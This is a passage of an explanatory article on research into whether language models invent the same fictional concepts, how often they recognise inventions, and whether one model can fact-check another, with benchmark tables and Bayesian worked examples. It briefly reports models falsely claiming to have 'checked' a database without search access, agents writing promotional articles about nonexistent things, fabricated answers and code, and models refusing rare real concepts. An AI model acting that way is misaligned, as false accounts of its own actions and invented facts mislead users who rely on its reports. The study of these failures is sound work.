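Researchers could extend the pretraining experiment described earlier by varying the architecture too. They would train transformers and Mamba models on each of two collections from different kinds of sources, then compare how well the models answer each other's invented questions. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Same data, same architecture | Same data, different architecture | Different data, same architecture | Different data, different architecture |
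|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar data is enough | High | High | Near chance | Near chance |
| Shared architecture is enough | High | Near chance | High | Near chance |
| Agreement requires both | High | Near chance | Near chance | Near chance |
| Either is enough | High | High | High | Near chance |
| Any competent model can use clues in the questions | High | High | High | High |

Real results would probably fall between these extremes. Suppose the four correctness rates, from left to right, were 55, 53, 50 and 48 percent. Sharing data would then add 5 points, and sharing an architecture would add 2. The remaining 23 points above chance would need another explanation, such as clues in the questions or features common to both collections.

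Researchers would need to train each combination from several random starts, so that one bad run couldn't determine the result. All the models would still learn by predicting the next token, so the experiment couldn't show whether that training goal matters. Researchers could test that by replacing the Mamba models with transformers trained as diffusion models.

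## Do models notice that the concept is invented, and can one check another?

Models can agree on an answer without treating the invented concept as real. The standard instruction was to answer with a letter from A to D, so a model had to ignore it to point out that the Zorban faith doesn't exist. Zhou and colleagues therefore ran two more tests to see how often models recognise that a concept is invented.

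The first test added a fifth option, E, to every question: "This question cannot be answered since the concept does not exist." Models chose it on 59 percent of direct questions and 28 percent of context questions. In the second test, each model was given the invented paragraphs behind the context questions and had to judge whether each one described a real concept in its subject. The models answered no 55 percent of the time.

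The table gives each model's results in percent. For comparison, the first column shows how often the model refused direct questions when it had only four options.

| Answer model | Refused direct questions (four options) | Chose E, direct | Chose E, context | Said the paragraph's concept wasn't real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 7 |
| GPT-4 | 25 | 78 | 41 | 69 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0 | 90 | 67 | 69 |
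| GPT-4 omni | 0 | 70 | 33 | 79 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0 | 35 | 9 | 35 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 7 | 69 | 27 | 74 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 56 | 89 | 51 | 77 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17 | 84 | 43 | 80 |
| Mistral 7B | 4 | 28 | 11 | 0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 3 | 37 | 12 | 34 |
| Mistral Large | 3 | 58 | 24 | 64 |
| Llama 3 8B | 11 | 41 | 11 | 43 |
| Llama 3 70B | 22 | 80 | 37 | 79 |
| Mean | 13 | 59 | 28 | 55 |

### Answering because there is no way out

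With four options, GPT-4 Turbo refused almost no direct questions and picked the intended answer on 54 percent of them. With the fifth option, on 90 percent of the questions it said that the concept didn't exist, which leaves only 10 percent. So on at least 44 percent (54 − 10), it picked the intended answer when it had four options but rejected the concept when it had five.

Models therefore often answer because the instructions don't allow them to reject the question. A student who suspects a misprint in an exam question will still tick a box if leaving it blank would lose the mark. Similarly, a model that picks the blue comet may be choosing the most plausible answer to a question it would reject if allowed.

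A low score is harder to interpret. GPT-3.5 chose the fifth option on only 9 percent of direct questions, either because it didn't recognise the inventions or because it rarely chooses an option of this kind. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work in which models often failed to choose "none of the above" even when instructed to. Mistral 7B accepted almost every paragraph as real but rejected 28 percent of direct questions, so it may tend to say yes when asked whether a text is accurate.

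Zhou and colleagues compare the 55 percent for paragraphs with the 28 percent for context questions, and conclude that models often recognise fiction when asked directly but can't use this knowledge when answering questions. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a full paragraph about a concept contains more to find fault with than a short question. The gap also varies a lot between models. GPT-4 omni rejected 79 percent of the paragraphs and 33 percent of the context questions, while GPT-4 Turbo rejected 69 and 67 percent. Asking the models outright whether the concept in each question exists would have been a better comparison.

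How often models chose the fifth option also depended on which model wrote the question. They chose it on 40 to 49 percent of direct questions written by the three Mistral models, and on 59 to 71 percent of those written by the other ten models. This supports the suspicion that the Mistral models' questions are less purely invented.

The biggest weakness of both tests is that they contain no real concepts, so a model that rejected everything would score 100 percent. GPT-4 Turbo may have scored 90 percent because it is good at recognising invented concepts, or because it readily rejects anything unfamiliar, including real but obscure theories.

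### How can a model tell that a name is unfamiliar?

Some models have an internal signal for whether they can recall facts about a name. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Google's Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal state into many separate features, to look for features active for only one group.

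They found several, mostly in the middle layers, that worked for all four kinds of name. One was active for Michael Jordan and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another for "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

To test whether these features affect what the model does, the researchers changed its internal state while it processed the name:

x_new = x + α × d

Here x is the internal state, d is the feature's direction, and α is the strength of the change. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smaller version of Gemma 2 refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and even one about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in the larger version of Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B.

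The "unknown" feature seems to work partly by interrupting recall. Later parts of the model normally attend to the name and retrieve facts about it, but they attended to it less when the feature was stronger. Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model, but the features also controlled refusals in the post-trained model. Post-training may therefore have taught the model to act on a signal it already had.

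Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, appears to decline to answer by default. Features that represent being unable to answer become active whenever a user asks something, and a familiar name suppresses them. When asked about Michael Jordan, the model answers that he plays basketball, but it apologises for not knowing when asked about Michael Batkin, because that name doesn't suppress the features.

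This suppression can go wrong when a model recognises a name but hasn't learned the answer. When a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous paper that he didn't write. Recognising his name was apparently enough to weaken the features that would have made the model decline to answer.

An invented concept might avoid a refusal in the same way. "Narrative Resonance" consists of familiar words, and every model can answer questions about why stories move readers. That familiarity could suppress a refusal even though the theory doesn't exist. However, "Turquoise Submarine" shows that familiar words aren't always enough, and Ferrando and colleagues studied the names of particular people, works and places, not theories. Researchers could test this idea by measuring the same features while a model processes the invented questions.

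A model can also have such a signal and still misreport what it knows. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 whether it was sure it knew a particular player or film, it leaned towards "yes" even for names it didn't know.

### Have newer models improved?

Models from 2025 and 2026 differ enormously in how they handle questions about things that don't exist. Arena, a site that compares AI models, reports results from BullshitBench v2, a set of 100 questions that combine real terms from fields such as law and physics in meaningless ways. Three models judge whether each reply clearly rejects the question, partly challenges it or accepts it. Across 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the share of clear rejections ranged from 2 to 91 percent:

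| Model | Clear rejections |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% |
| GPT-4 omni | 12% |
| Mistral Large | 2% |

A developer's newest model isn't always its best at noticing that a concept is invented. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse than Gemini 3 Pro, and petergpt's project page for *BullshitBench v2* lists 34 clear rejections for the chat version of GPT-5.5. More reasoning didn't reliably help, and it reduced the number of rejections in several model families. Arena suggests that training models to solve whatever problem they receive may make them less likely to question it.

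These scores depend partly on how a model phrases its reply. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, a critique of the method, describes a reply in which Gemini 2.0 Flash noted that "Fiduciary Intensity" is not a standard legal term, then defined it anyway. All three judges gave the reply the lowest score. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored highest, is also one of the judges, so the test may favour its style.

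The wording of a question matters as much as the choice of model. On *PhantomBench*, models did better when asked whether a thing exists than when asked what it means, and some of the differences are much larger than the averages given earlier suggest. Gemini 2.5 Pro treated an invented technical term as real 3 percent of the time when asked whether it existed, but 35 percent when asked what it meant. For GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI, the figures were 4 and 55 percent at its low reasoning setting, and 2 and 41 percent at the medium one. But for invented events and other named entities, asking about existence didn't help Gemini 2.5 Pro, which failed 29 percent of the time with either question.

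*PhantomBench* also includes the control that Zhou and colleagues lacked. The models that most often declined to answer questions about invented concepts also declined more often when the concept was real and common. Across eight models, the rate of declining for invented concepts correlated strongly with the rate for rare real concepts (0.76) and only weakly with the rate for common ones (0.32). Models may therefore be detecting that a concept is unfamiliar rather than invented.

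Programming offers a clearer test, because a request can be provably impossible. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) reports a test in which 17 models received 270 requests that no program could satisfy. The models wrote code with no basis in reality 54 percent of the time and refused 31 percent of the time. In the remaining cases they found a legitimate way around the problem, such as correcting a misspelled name. They wrongly refused only one of 1,547 requests that could be satisfied.

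### What does a second model's agreement prove?

Zhou and colleagues argue that if models make up the same things, one model may be poor at detecting another's inventions. Their results support this when the check is to ask a second model the same multiple-choice question and see whether it gives the same answer.

Suppose that someone reads about an unfamiliar concept in a chatbot's reply and considers it equally likely to be real or invented. They turn one of the chatbot's claims into a question with four options and give it to a second model. If the concept is real, the second model picks the chatbot's answer 90 percent of the time. If the concept is invented, it does so with probability a. After the two models agree, the probability that the concept is real is

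(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × a) = 0.9 / (0.9 + a)

The table shows the result for three values of a. The second and third values are the average correctness rates when the question model and the answer model came from different developers.

| How often the models agree on inventions | Probability that the concept is real if they agree | Probability that it is real if they disagree |
|---|---|---|
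| 25% (blind guessing) | 78% | 12% |
| 53% (direct questions) | 63% | 18% |
| 86% (context questions) | 51% | 42% |

A second model's agreement is almost no evidence that a concept is real if the model would agree 90 percent of the time about a real concept and 86 percent of the time about an invented one. Even if ten models answered independently and all agreed, the probability that the concept is real would rise only from 50 to 61 percent (0.9¹⁰ / (0.9¹⁰ + 0.86¹⁰)). In practice, models don't answer independently, so their agreement would probably be weaker evidence than this.

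The prior of 50 percent and the agreement rate of 90 percent are illustrative. The calculation also assumes the second model has to choose one of the four answers. With a fifth option like the one in Zhou and colleagues' test, models would reject 28 percent of the context questions, so they could agree on at most 72 percent. Agreement would then raise the probability to at least 56 percent, or to at least 73 percent if GPT-4 Turbo were the second model. This assumes the extra option doesn't lead models to reject real concepts.

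### Is asking directly any better?

The second test, in which models judged the paragraphs, is closer to real fact-checking. In the published results, models rejected on average 60 percent of their own paragraphs and 54 percent of other models'. This comparison is fair because each model counts equally as a writer and as a judge. If shared imagination made inventions hard to detect, models should have rejected their own paragraphs less often than other models'.

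The results also don't show that models are worse at detecting inventions by other models than inventions by people. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier studies that found model-written misinformation harder to detect than human-written misinformation, but their own experiment included no inventions by people. The question models also had instructions to make their concepts sound real, unlike an assistant that makes an honest mistake.

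Asking a second model directly whether a concept is real can be much more informative than checking whether the models agree. Suppose that the second model rejects 55 percent of invented concepts and 5 percent of real ones, and that the prior is again 50 percent. A concept it accepts has a 68 percent chance of being real (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.45)), and one it rejects has a 92 percent chance of being invented (0.55 / (0.55 + 0.05)). Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a better detector, rejecting 80 percent of the paragraphs. At that rate, and with the same 5 percent of real concepts rejected, an accepted concept would have an 83 percent chance of being real.

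Those figures depend heavily on the 5 percent, which is an assumption. If the model instead rejected 30 percent of real concepts, a concept it accepted would have only a 61 percent chance of being real, and one it rejected would have a 65 percent chance of being invented. The missing control therefore matters as much for fact-checking as for understanding the experiment.

One can also ask the second model an open question, such as what Narrative Resonance is, without showing it the first model's answer. Two models are much less likely to invent the same thing independently than to pick it from a list. A match would therefore be better evidence, as it was for Naser's academic references, but it wouldn't be proof, because models invent some of the same software packages.

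An open question also makes it easier for a model to decline to answer. In *The Future of Facts* (2026), GPT-5.4 models and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined open questions more often when a correct answer was harder to produce. None of the tested models declined when asked to verify a claim. Gemini models often replied that they had "checked" a database, although as far as the researchers could tell, the models had no web search.

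Showing the second model a persuasive text about the invention is riskier. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) measures how often models recommend something that doesn't exist after one agent in a group of AI agents writes an article promoting it. Claude Opus 5 did so 15 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 36 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 65 percent. Letting them search again lowered these rates by only 2 to 5 points. The agents rarely refused to write the article. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 13 of 540 times, Claude Opus 5 refused 3 times, and the other eight models never did.

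A model can accept another's invention by treating what it reads as true, so these failures don't require shared imagination. Checking against an outside source avoids both problems. *PhantomBench* notes that web search often helps chatbots reject invented concepts, since the search finds nothing. Search works less well for rare concepts and in languages other than English, and it could mislead if the web contains pages that present a model's inventions as fact, like the papers attributed to Elena Vasquez, who doesn't exist.

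### Can models that imagine alike be creative?

Zhou and colleagues also question whether models that imagine similar things can be useful creative partners. Their multiple-choice results are weak evidence for this doubt, since two models could pick the same plot twist from a list of four and still write very different stories.

Duke University's *LLMs Are Different. LLMs Are the Same* describes a study in which Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave three creativity tests to 22 models and more than 100 people. The tests asked for unusual uses of an object, ten words as different from each other as possible, and a chain of up to 20 associations. A single model could outscore a single person, but the models' answers were much more alike than the people's. Telling the models to be more creative increased the variety only slightly.

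A writer who wants one good idea may therefore lose little by asking a model. The problem arises when many writers do this, or when one writer asks several models hoping for different ideas. Wenger recommends brainstorming with a diverse group of people instead.
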